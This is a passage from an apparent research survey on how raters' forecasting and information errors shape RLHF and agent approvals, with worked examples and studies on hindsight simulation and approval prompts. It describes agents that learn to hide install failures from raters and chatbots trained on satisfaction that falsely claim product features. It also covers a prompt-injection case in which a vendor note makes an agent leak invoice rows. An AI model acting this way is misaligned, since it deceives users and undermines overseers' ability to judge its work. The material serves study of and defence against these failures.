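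Developers can also leave the model as it is, have it produce several outputs each time, and use the highest-scoring one. With 16 outputs, there is an 81% chance that at least one proposes deletion, so the agent deletes about as often as it does after strong training.

A behavior becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(λr) is higher for outputs that show it than for outputs that don't. When training is weak, comparing average scores is enough. When training is strong, a few very high scores can dominate this average, so a behavior that raters usually mark down can still spread if they greatly overrate some examples of it. Training has almost no effect on a behavior that the starting model practically never shows, because it only reweights outputs the model already produces. Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimization can amplify a bias but doesn't create it. In their computational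 experiments, reward gaps in favor of agreement were common and predicted which way the models' behavior would drift.

Training can increase the raters' error. Suppose an agent always proposes the deletion but can describe it in two ways. Raters put p at 2% after reading a plain list of facts and at 1% after reading a fluent plan, which gives scores of +3.8 and +6.9. If the agent starts out using each description half the time, training with λ at 1 makes it use the fluent plan 96% of the time. The raters' average estimate drops from 1.5% to just over 1%, although the raters haven't changed, so a developer who relied on a measurement from before training would underestimate their error.

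Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. A similar penalty could work for deletions, but only if the developer already knows that raters overrate them.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can be wrong about what an agent has already done as well as about what will follow. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study raters who see only part of an agent's work, such as a log of its commands. In their model, the rater sees an observation o, forms beliefs about what may have happened, and goes by the average value of those possibilities. The choice rule becomes

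P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(E[G | o_A] − E[G | o_B]))

where G is the total reward of what really happened and E is an average over the rater's beliefs. Standard training ignores the beliefs, so it favors agents whose work looks good in the log.

In one of their examples, an agent has to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. The agent can try to install it normally, skip the installation, or try to install it with a setting that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure.

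Suppose a working installation is worth 6 points, skipping it 0, a failure that appears in the log −4, and a hidden failure −5, because the user then has to find out what went wrong. The installation works half the time. Trying it normally is worth +1 on average and trying it with errors hidden is worth +0.5, so the agent should try normally. But if the rater thinks that a silent log means a hidden failure only 10% of the time and a skipped installation otherwise, the rater values a silent log at −0.5. Hiding errors then appears to be worth +2.75, and the agent learns to hide them. Hiding errors appears better than trying normally as long as the rater thinks that fewer than 80% of silent logs conceal a failure.

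The rater's 10% might have been about right for the agent before training. After training, the agent never skips the installation, so a silent log always means the installation failed. Lang and colleagues note that a perfect reasoner who knew exactly how the agent behaves would give correct ratings on average, even without seeing anything. This suggests checking a sample of silent logs throughout training and telling raters how many were failures.

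Lang and colleagues call this behavior deceptive inflation. The trained agent looks better to raters than the best possible agent does, and they overestimate it more. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which an agent does worse work to keep raters from underestimating it. In Lang and colleagues' example, installing the NumPy package normally prints nothing when it succeeds. If raters suspect that no output means the agent skipped the installation, the agent learns to print a long log, which the raters would rather not see. An agent cleaning up a disk might similarly learn to ask the user to confirm each of 412 files.

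They prove that if training on such ratings produces an agent that isn't truly the best, and the best agent wouldn't have looked best to the raters, then at least one of these problems must occur. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

If the developer knows what raters believe, it can account for those beliefs when fitting the reward. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases in which standard training failed, and the method found the best behavior in three, one of them by luck. The method can fail because a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent had hidden the error messages, so the developer can't learn from any number of ratings how much the raters would mind the hiding. The researchers also knew their simulated rater's beliefs exactly, which no developer does. They show that small mistakes about the beliefs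 do little harm, but only when the ratings contain enough information to determine the reward.

### Mistakes that a system can learn

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider a system that answers questions and an evaluator that rewards the answers it believes are true. The evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, for some training question, the system's best guess at what the evaluator believes differs from its best guess at the truth. They prove that if the evaluator makes such a mistake, every "robustly capable" system (one that gives the best-rewarded answers under any change in conditions) becomes an evaluation simulator, which gives the answer the evaluator would give even when it knows that answer is wrong. Unpredictable mistakes are less harmful, because a system that can't anticipate them may still do best by answering honestly.

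Whether a forecasting error is learnable in this sense depends on the question. Suppose a system correctly estimates that p is 5% and predicts that raters will think it is 2%. If they ask whether anybody will need the files, the most likely answer is "no" at either probability, so the system can answer truthfully and still be rewarded. If they ask whether deletions like this one lose more time than they save, the true answer is "yes" but the raters believe it is "no", so a system trained to get the highest reward will answer "no".

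No real system is optimal under every change in conditions. The theorem also assumes that an answer affects nothing except the reward, so it covers questions about the deletion but not the deletion itself. Still, it is a reason to worry more about consistent errors as systems get better at predicting their raters. A second theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method has no way of preferring one capable system over another, it may still produce an evaluation simulator, so better ratings during training don't guarantee honesty afterwards.

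In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between a shopping chatbot's beliefs and what it tells customers. They tested Llama-3-8B, a small language model, before and after training on customers' immediate satisfaction. When the chatbot had no information about whether the cheapest product had the feature a customer wanted, it claimed that the product did in 21% of conversations before training and 85% after. When it had information that the feature was missing, the share rose from 12% to 68%. They also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. Training had weakened the link between the model's beliefs and its claims much more than it had confused the model about the products.

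### How hindsight simulation works

In *RLHS* (Findings of ACL 2026), Liang, Hu and three colleagues propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a method intended to stop a chatbot from earning reward by influencing people's predictions.

Let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation and s the true state of the world, including which features each television has. EU(s, z) is the total benefit the customer can expect from what they go on to do. The two values are then

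foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the customer's beliefs

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the world model

The customer's state of mind affects both values, because what the chatbot says influences what the customer buys. The foresight value also depends on what the customer thinks they are getting, which the chatbot influences too.

In one test case, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Option C has it and costs $1,438. Option B costs $1,010, but the chatbot's information doesn't give its resolution. Suppose B has a 30% chance of being 8K. Buying either television is worth −1 if it lacks 8K. If it has 8K, B is worth +1 and C, which costs more, is worth +0.7. The customer is 95% sure of whatever the chatbot claims, so the foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = +0.9 if the chatbot recommends B as an 8K television and about +0.6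 if it recommends C. The unsupported claim about B would therefore get the higher immediate rating. The hindsight values are −0.4 on average for B and +0.7 for C.

To train a chatbot on hindsight values, the developer repeats this loop:

1. The chatbot answers the customer's questions.
2. The customer, who may be a real person or a language model, decides what to buy.
3. The world model generates an outcome, such as a television arriving with 4K resolution.
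4. The rater considers both the conversation and the outcome, then rates the chatbot or compares it with another one.
5. The developer uses the ratings for training in the usual way.

For a robot, the outcome in step 3 could be a predicted video.

The world model's prompt must leave out the conversation. If it included the false claim that option B has 8K, the model might predict that an 8K television will arrive, and the chatbot would be rewarded for distorting the prediction instead of misleading the customer. When the developer leaves the conversation out, a false claim can still change what the customer buys, but it can't improve what arrives. Liang and colleagues argue that this works even if the chatbot's own model generates the outcomes, because any inaccuracies don't depend on what the chatbot said.

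That is only partly true. The customer's choice depends on what the chatbot said, and the world model may be less accurate for some choices than for others. If it wrongly predicts that every television of a certain brand has 8K, the chatbot can get more reward by steering customers to that brand. The world model and the rater together form the evaluator, so the chatbot can learn to exploit the world model's errors as well as the rater's.

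Separating words from consequences is also harder when an agent acts for itself. To simulate a file deletion, the world model needs as input the folder the agent plans to delete. The developer can still hide the agent's explanation so that a fluent plan doesn't improve the simulated outcome. But if the world model sets p at 1%, deletion will look like a good idea however the agent describes it.

### How far ahead to simulate

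A simulation has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues calculate how much this can matter when rewards further in the future count for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If the simulation covers N steps, the estimated difference in value between two ways of behaving is off by at most

γ^(N+1)(r̄ − r̲)/(1 − γ)

where r̄ and r̲ are the highest and lowest possible rewards in a single step.

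If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the bound is 9 when N is 0, about 3.1 when N is 10, and about 0.05 when N is 50. If γ is 0.99, which gives the distant future more weight, the bound starts at 99 and is still about 60 when N is 50. The bound falls below 1 after 21 steps when γ is 0.9 and after 458 steps when γ is 0.99. These are worst cases, since the formula allows the largest possible difference in every step after the simulation ends. Liang and colleagues describe ordinary RLHF as the case where N is 0.

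In the folder example, a short simulation can mislead. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone will need a file within a year, spread evenly over 52 weeks, and ignore discounting. If the simulation stops after four weeks, only 0.4% of runs would include a loss, and deletion would appear to have an average net gain of 8.8 minutes. The simulation would have to cover at least 34 weeks for the average to be negative.

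The bound covers only the error from cutting the future short. It assumes that events are as likely in the simulation as in reality. If the world model puts p at 1% when it is really 5%, the deletion looks worth +6.9 minutes instead of −5.5, and simulating another ten years won't change that. The mathematics also assumes that the rater follows the standard choice rule and has no hindsight bias or outcome bias.

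A single simulated outcome is as poor a guide to rare harms as a single real one. But simulations take few resources and harm no one, so the developer can run 1,200 of them and tell raters how many ended in a loss. Some world models produce such a summary directly. *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (2026) describes one, built on a small language model, that predicts how other people will respond to something an agent says or does. It groups the possible responses and gives each group a probability and an average value. It can also assign some probability to an undescribed "other" group, which might help account for possibilities nobody has thought of. The developer could show raters, for example, a 95% chance of saving 10 minutes and a 5% chance of losing 300, so they wouldn't have to imagine the outcomes themselves.

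### The experiments

Liang and colleagues tested their method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each option had a price and eight features, such as screen resolution or the freshness of the fish. The researchers trained two small chatbots, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 comparisons each. No human took part in this training. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, visited two stores with different chatbots, chose what to buy, and decided which store had served it better.

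One group of chatbots learned from ratings given right after the conversation. Another learned from ratings given after the customer found out whether the purchase had the required feature. The researchers then measured the customers' satisfaction and their true utility, a score for how good the purchase really was. These are the results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task, with satisfaction on a normalized scale:

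| Training method | When the customer rated | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | +0.18 |
| PPO | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| PPO | After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | +0.12 |

DPO trains directly on a fixed set of comparisons. PPO has the chatbot write new answers during training and uses a reward model to score them, so the chatbot has more chances to learn what customers overrate. With immediate ratings, PPO led to significantly worse purchases than DPO, as expected if training amplifies the raters' errors.

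The last row is encouraging, because a developer may not have a better simulator than the chatbot's own model. That model simulated outcomes less accurately than the 70B model, but true utility fell only from +0.18 to +0.12.

The researchers also tested the trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online. They gave each participant a shopping scenario with a requirement such as 8K resolution. Half used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with simulated outcomes. Participants chose which questions to ask, read answers the chatbot had written in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

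At first the two chatbots got similar average ratings, 3.74 for the one trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the other. In the second round, the averages were 2.65 and 3.71. True utility was −0.16 with the first chatbot and +0.43 with the second. The regret rate, based on how many buyers chose to return the product, was 0.64 with the first and 0.23 with the second. A company that looked only at immediate satisfaction would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. For the first chatbot, immediate ratings had no significant correlation with true utility.

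The training also affected tasks other than shopping. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognize made-up answers, Llama-3-8B scored 0.57 before the training, 0.50 after training on immediate ratings and 0.58 after training with simulated outcomes. Training with simulated outcomes improved the original model's results on several measures in another test, TrustLLM.

### What the chatbots' customers couldn't see

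These results are good evidence that training a chatbot on immediate ratings can make it mislead people, and that showing raters an outcome can prevent this. They are weaker evidence about errors in forecasting. The customers mainly lacked a fact about the product, which they learned from the simulated outcome. Showing raters the product specifications would probably have had much the same effect. Liang and colleagues distinguish their work from Lang and colleagues' by its focus on what users do after the conversation, but in both cases the rater is missing information that already exists.

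File deletion is different because no specification lists which files somebody will need next year. Simulating the outcome requires estimating how often people need old files, which none of the three advice tasks tests. The requirements in those tasks were also easy to check. If someone asks a chatbot whether to move to another city, a world model would have to predict how that person will feel a year later, and it might make the same mistakes as the raters because it learned from what people write.

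The artificial customer is another weak point. Liang and colleagues checked it by having 30 people judge each of 10 scenarios. The model's preferred store matched the majority's choice all 10 times, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. With only 10 scenarios, though, a model that agreed with the majority 74% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. The comparison also doesn't show whether the model makes the forecasting errors that psychologists have found in people, such as judging a detailed story more likely than a general one.

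In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot learned to leave things out. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A had them and cost $950, and option B had them and cost $770. Option C cost $584, but the chatbot had no information on whether it had adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed C had them, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with simulated outcomes said A was the only option that met the requirement, so the customer bought A and paid $180 more than necessary.

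The simulated outcome couldn't reveal this mistake because it showed that the dishwasher had the adjustable racks the customer wanted but included nothing about the other dishwashers. This is the problem Lang and colleagues describe, but in the simulation rather than the conversation, and the chatbot could learn to conceal whatever the simulation leaves out. Liang and colleagues also tried a version in which customers got full information afterwards. For the dishwashers, that would mean a list of the features and prices of all three. For a cleanup agent, it would mean simulating what happens if the agent deletes the folder, leaves it alone, or moves it to a backup drive.

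### Newer models and longer tasks

Llama-2-7B (2023) and Llama-3-8B (2024) are far weaker than current systems. Liang and colleagues expect their method to improve as world models do, but a more capable chatbot could be better at identifying what the simulation omits. The experiments used only one chatbot size per model generation, so they can't show which effect is larger.

Several studies from the second half of 2026 use predicted consequences in training, with newer models or longer tasks, but they don't repeat the RLHS experiment. Liang and colleagues had warned that asking a world model a simple question may not be enough for processes with many stages. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), agents work on tasks of up to 40 steps and get a reward of 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise. A world model predicts only the next observation after each possible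 action. A second model, called a critic, then estimates the chance of finishing the task from there, and the change in that chance is the action's score. This avoids simulating all 40 steps, but errors in the critic's estimates affect the scores. The method also needs tasks where a program can check whether the agent succeeded.

Simulated people are harder to check. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommendation system on predictions of how users will react to items. In a 10-round test, the trained system earned more reward than the alternatives, but the simulator assigned the reward, so the test doesn't show that real users would have been happier. The researchers attributed 48% of the simulator's mistakes, the largest share, to choices that were inherently random or depended on information the simulator didn't have.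 They describe the simulator as a useful proxy and "not an oracle". It also predicts engagement, which is closer to an immediate rating than to a judgment of whether the recommendation did the user any good.

A developer can catch some of these mistakes by comparing predictions with real results. In *Prospective Hindsight* (2026), an agent takes an action and predicts, without seeing the result, whether it will succeed. Training then weights cases differently when the prediction and the result disagree. A developer could test a world model in a similar way by having it predict the consequences of 400 past deletions with recorded results. If somebody needed the deleted file in 20 of those cases and the model predicts a loss in only four, raters shouldn't see its simulations until the developer has corrected it.

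None of these methods shows simulated outcomes to human raters. To test whether doing so corrects their forecasts, researchers could choose actions with a known rate of rare losses, then ask one group to rate the actions immediately and another to rate them after seeing a set of simulated outcomes. A third group should see only the known loss rate before rating, since that number alone might help raters as much as the simulation does.

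## Judging a software agent's actions before they run

A software agent will often ask its user for approval before deleting a folder. The answer is a yes-or-no foresight rating, which the user usually gives while doing other work. Most approval prompts show only the action, though they would be a natural place to show simulated outcomes too.

### What the approver sees

A plan preview lists the agent's steps before any of them runs. A step confirmation shows one action and waits for an answer. An action log records what the agent has done so far. Magentic-UI, an interface described in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), offers all three. Some products also let the user edit an action or attach a comment, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). An edit or comment gives the developer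 a hint about why the user objected, which a plain "no" doesn't.

All of these describe what the agent does and leave the user to work out the effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In a typical prompt, the user saw a command such as "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

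The user has to imagine side effects, including damage outside the project the agent is working on. Of the 207 reports with actual or demonstrated harm, 42% involved such damage. The user also has to guess whether the damage could be reversed. Where the reports gave enough detail, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent, 29% took considerable effort to repair and 31% were easy to fix. Other people can be affected too. Leaks of secrets such as passwords made up 17% of the cases, and once a stranger has seen a secret, the exposure can't be undone.

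Most users in these reports (83%) noticed the harm immediately, while 10% noticed later and 8% never did. The real share of late discoveries is probably higher, because people can't report a loss they haven't noticed.

### Approval fatigue

A long session can produce hundreds of approval prompts. If each took half a minute, 200 of them would take 100 minutes, so many users start approving without reading, which is called approval fatigue. In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had let the agent run without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't contain enough information for the user to decide.

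Careless approvals can also affect training. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that tired users approve whatever sounds fluent. If developers treat those approvals as signs of success, agents will learn to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even less likely. The paper bases this argument on earlier research and doesn't measure this feedback loop.

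Asking users for confirmation at better moments can help. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents that made mistakes. A mathematical model chose a few points during each task to ask for confirmation. This cut the time per task by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred it. But they were checking steps the agent had already taken, so the study shows the value of catching errors early and provides little evidence about how well people foresee an action's consequences.

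### Why people approve the wrong things

People can approve a harmful action because they predict its consequences wrongly, because they aren't paying attention, or because they lack some fact. Showing them simulated outcomes might correct a bad prediction, but it won't help someone who clicks "yes" without reading, and someone who lacks a fact only needs to be shown that fact.

The main experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used finished tasks, so participants didn't have to predict anything. Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged eight answers an agent had found online, half of them wrong. They had a standard log with screenshots for every answer, and for four of the answers they also had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Accuracy was 73% with the log alone and 77% with the list added, a difference of two judgments out of 48.

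The reported averages imply that people accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display. With the list, they were more confident in those mistakes (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6), but they found errors faster (in 230 seconds on average, compared with 271).

The problem here was mostly that important information was hard to find. In an earlier round with 12 other people, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six attempts, it couldn't find the youth price and guessed, and only three of the users noticed. In another round, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers when they saw the process as a flowchart and 65% when they saw requirements and assumptions, although the tasks differed. This somewhat supports the idea that a plausible plan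 makes people overconfident.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues tested websites that used manipulative tricks, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing the user's data. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and supervised an agent, OpenAI's Operator, on eight others by watching a recording. Letting the video play counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as an objection. Of the people supervising the agent, 80% avoided the pre-ticked box, compared with 33% of those working alone. The paper reports that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its figures show better results in ten, no difference in four and worse results in two.

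Much of the benefit came from caution. People often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, and so avoided tricks they hadn't noticed. They reported noticing slightly fewer tricks than when they worked alone, and several had looked only at the product or browser tab the agent had chosen.

This is mainly inattention, since most of the tricks were visible, though a few websites hid important information. Every website contained a trick, so the study can't show how many harmless tasks such caution would stop. Operator also deserves some of the credit, because in an earlier test without supervisors it had either avoided each trick or paused to ask.

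Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers each do six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two, it passed the check but had a hidden defect. The programmers knew that the check covered only basic functions, and they could read, run and change the code.

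The programmers fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did more than the required check in 65 of the 71 cases, so idleness wasn't the main reason, but many of these extra checks couldn't have revealed the defect. For instance, one program added up a member's charges and ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not expose this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would. The programmers produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases and recognized it in 30 of them.

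So the main problem was missing information, which the programmers could have obtained by running the right test. Attention may have mattered too. Right after a task with a visible failure, they fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects, but when a correct task came in between, they fixed one of 11. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence.

None of these three studies measures failed foresight, but a developer can test for it by varying what approvers see. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, or canaries. Someone who approves an email to an obviously wrong address probably isn't reading. If people catch the canaries but approve bad deletions, the developer can add facts they may lack, such as a list of programs that use the folder. If they have all the available facts and still put p at 2% when it is 5%, the error is in their forecast.

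### Stating the consequence in the prompt

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested people's decisions before an agent's action ran. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so a user who sees only this request has little reason to refuse.

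The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the prompt. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the proposed actions broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
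| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted estimate, a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, has a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions whether they saw the log or the statement.

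The statement said that the attachment contained raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. This information came from a record of how the agent had made the file, so nobody had to predict an uncertain event. The study therefore tests whether people decide better when they don't have to piece the facts together, but the answer remains uncertain. It doesn't test whether a statement such as "somebody needs a file in 5% of these cases" would help.

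Real users see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did. Suppose one request in 100 is unsafe and loses the user 300 minutes if approved, a safe one saves 10 minutes, and people approve at the same rates as in the study. Compared with the short description, the best prompt then leads users to refuse about 19 more safe requests for each additional unsafe one it stops, which loses them 187 minutes. They also spend another 91 minutes reading. The prompt is barely worthwhile, because it saves 300 minutes and 278 are lost. Hossain and colleagues also warn that people may get used to approving when violations are rare.

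### Dry runs, sandboxes and emulated tools

Some commands have a dry-run option, which lists what the command would do without doing it. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because that symbol stands for the home directory in a command. A dry run could have revealed the mistake. But the user can't learn from a list of files whether anyone will need them next year.

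When a program has no such option, the agent can run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can change. Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxes often blocked legitimate work, and that repeated requests to run commands outside the sandbox led users to turn it off. They built YoloFS, a file system that lets the agent work normally but holds its changes until the user accepts them, an approach called staging. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 permissions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and its success rate was about the same.

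They also tested it on 11 commands with hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. After each command, the agent saw a list of the changed files. It noticed and undid the damage in eight cases. In the other three it accepted the changes, once because it took the deletion of a source folder for a normal part of deployment. The user could still have rejected them, but no people took part in the tests, so we don't know how many users would have.

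Staging lets people see an action's immediate effects on files before deciding whether to accept them. It can't do this once a program has sent an email or read a password, so YoloFS asks before allowing access to sensitive files.

A language model can also simulate a tool that is too risky to run. In ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, one model makes up the results of an agent's actions and another judges whether they caused harm. The first version covered 36 sets of tools and 144 test cases. In a human evaluation, 68.8% of the failures it found could really happen, so almost a third of its warnings were unfounded. The models it used are long out of date, and it was built to test agents, not to inform the people who approve their actions.

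Newer systems predict what clicks and other actions will do on a real screen. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) presents a model that describes in words how the screen will change and then draws the new screen. *SafePred* (2026) uses a model to predict long-term and irreversible effects too, and *SeerGuard* (2026) predicts the risks of actions on phones. These predictions go to the agent or to an automatic filter. *R-WoM* (2025) uses software tutorials to help a model predict what a program will do, but *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) reports that agents with tutorials don't gain much from predictions. Human approvers might gain more, since few of them will have read the tutorials.

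A perfectly accurate prediction of the next screen can also leave out the important consequence. For example, an emptied folder looks the same whether or not somebody needs the deleted files.

Nobody appears to have tested whether predictions from these systems improve people's approvals. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) comes close, but it had people rank whole agents instead of judging single actions. Participants predicted which of three coding agents would do best, read simulated replays in which a model played the participant, and ranked the agents again. A changed ranking would show that the replays influenced people, but testing whether they improved accuracy would require comparing the rankings with the agents' real results.

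*Foresee* (2026), a study of generated previews for people's own tasks, suggests that a prediction may fail to help if it doesn't link to something users can check or change right away. Without such a link, some users understood that a warning was hypothetical but saw little reason to look into it. On that evidence, "somebody may need these files" would be a poor warning. A better one would be "the monthly backup script reads this file", with a button to open the script.

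### Choosing between a preview, a dry run and a refusal

Forecasting errors matter much less when the user can undo the action. Suppose the agent keeps a copy of the old folder on another drive, so that a missing file costs five minutes instead of 300. The value of the deletion in minutes is then

(1 − p) × 10 − p × 5 = 10 − 15p

which stays positive until p reaches 67%, compared with 3.2% when there is no copy. A user who thinks p is 2% when it is really 5% will still make the right decision.

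But a copy helps only if it still exists when someone needs the file. If people are equally likely to need a file at any time during the year, a trash folder that keeps files for 30 days would prevent only 8% of the losses. At a p of 5%, the deletion would still lose 4.3 minutes on average. The trash would have to keep files for about 136 days for the deletion to break even.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks some actions, allows others automatically and asks a person about the rest, based on how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. A developer should also consider how visible the effects are, because an undo button is useless if nobody notices the mistake in time. The sorting could work like this:

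1. Work out what the action would change, whatever form it takes. As Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, point out, a single click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation.
2. Find out whether the user could reverse the change, at what cost and until when. Treat anything that sends a message or reveals a secret as irreversible.
3. Ask whether the user will see the effects that matter, either in a preview or before the chance to undo them runs out.
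4. Choose from the table.

| | Effects easy to see | Effects hidden or delayed |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversible** | Let the action run and list the changes, as when renaming project files | Do a dry run or stage the changes, then keep a copy until problems would have appeared, as when updating a billing program |
| **Irreversible** | Show an exact preview and ask, as when sending an email | Refuse and suggest a reversible alternative, as when permanently deleting old files |

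This roughly matches what users want. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students didn't want an agent to interrupt them while it searched files, but nearly all were unhappy when it sent an email without showing them first. An email preview should also show where any attachment came from, since a reader couldn't tell anything about the invoices from the name "report.csv".

Refusal should be rare because it also stops useful work. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that labels an action "unknown" when it lacks the evidence to judge it. When the monitor had only partial records and blocked every unknown action, the agents' completion rate on legitimate tasks fell to 77%. The researchers suggest sending such cases to a person and stating which evidence is missing.

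An agent can usually free up disk space by moving an old folder to another drive instead of deleting it. If there is no other drive and the user still wants the space, the decision depends on a forecast of the consequences of deleting the folder. The prompt should then show the rater the record for similar folders and ask separately how likely a loss is and how large it would be.

A developer who trains agents on approvals should leave out actions that ran under a standing permission, because nobody judged them.

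## Separating what raters want from what they expect in robot training

Raters who help train a robot often compare two short clips of it at work. Most clips end before the task does, so a rater may prefer one for what happens in it or for where it seems to lead. The second kind of preference depends on the rater's belief about what comes next, which may be wrong. Ideally, the developer would learn only the rater's goals from these choices and let the robot work out how to reach them. This requires a preference model with separate terms for goals and beliefs.

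Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car drives toward the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car is about to crash but escapes with a scrape. A rater who counted only what happens during the clips would choose the first, because a scrape is worse than no damage. The researchers suspect most people would choose the second.

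### Three ways to score a clip

Under the standard choice rule, raters are more likely to pick the clip with the higher score. Preference models for robots differ in how they calculate that score. The most common choice is the partial return, the sum of the rewards inside the clip. If the clip has T steps and r_t is the reward at step t, then

partial return = r_0 + r_1 + … + r_(T−1)

Knox and colleagues proposed using regret instead, which measures how far the robot's actions fall short of the best ones:

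regret = sum over all steps of [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)]

V*(s_t) is the most reward the robot can expect from situation s_t onward, and Q*(s_t, a_t) is the most it can expect if it first takes action a_t. The best action has zero regret, and raters should prefer the clip with less regret. When each action has only one possible result, a clip's total regret simplifies to V*(s_0) − (partial return + V*(s_T)). This is the most reward the robot could have collected from the start, minus the reward it collected during the clip plus the most it can still collect afterward.

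Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose the bootstrapped return, which adds the rater's own estimate V of what will follow the clip:

bootstrapped return = r_0 + r_1 + … + r_(T−1) + V(s_T)

This V can be wrong. It is simply whatever the rater expects.

Suppose a scrape deducts 5 points, a crash deducts 100 and driving deducts none. The clip of the car heading for the wall has a partial return of 0, a regret of 100 and a bootstrapped return of −100. The clip with the scrape has a partial return of −5, a bootstrapped return of −5 and a regret of 0, because a scrape was the best the driver could do. Only partial return favors the first clip.

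Marklund and Van Roy use a grid with a treasure to show how a false belief can change a rater's choice. In a simpler version with invented numbers, seven cells lie in a row, numbered 1 to 7 from left to right, and the treasure is in cell 7. Each move costs 1 point, and reaching the treasure earns 10 points and ends the task. The robot starts in cell 2. In clip A it moves one cell left, and in clip B it moves two cells right. One rater knows there is a wall to the left of cell 1. Another believes the row wraps around, so that a robot leaving cell 1 on the left comes out in cell 7.

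The first rater expects the robot to need six more moves from cell 1 and three from cell 4, so V is 4 at cell 1 and 7 at cell 4. The second rater expects it to need only one more move from cell 1, so V is 9 there.

| Score | Rater's map | Clip A (left) | Clip B (right) | Better clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Either | −1 | −2 | A |
| Regret | Wall | 2 | 0 | B |
| Regret | Wraps around | 0 | 3 | A |
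| Bootstrapped return | Wall | 3 | 5 | B |
| Bootstrapped return | Wraps around | 8 | 5 | A |

Both raters want the robot to reach the treasure quickly. They choose different clips only because they have different maps in mind.

### What the robot learns from a mistaken choice

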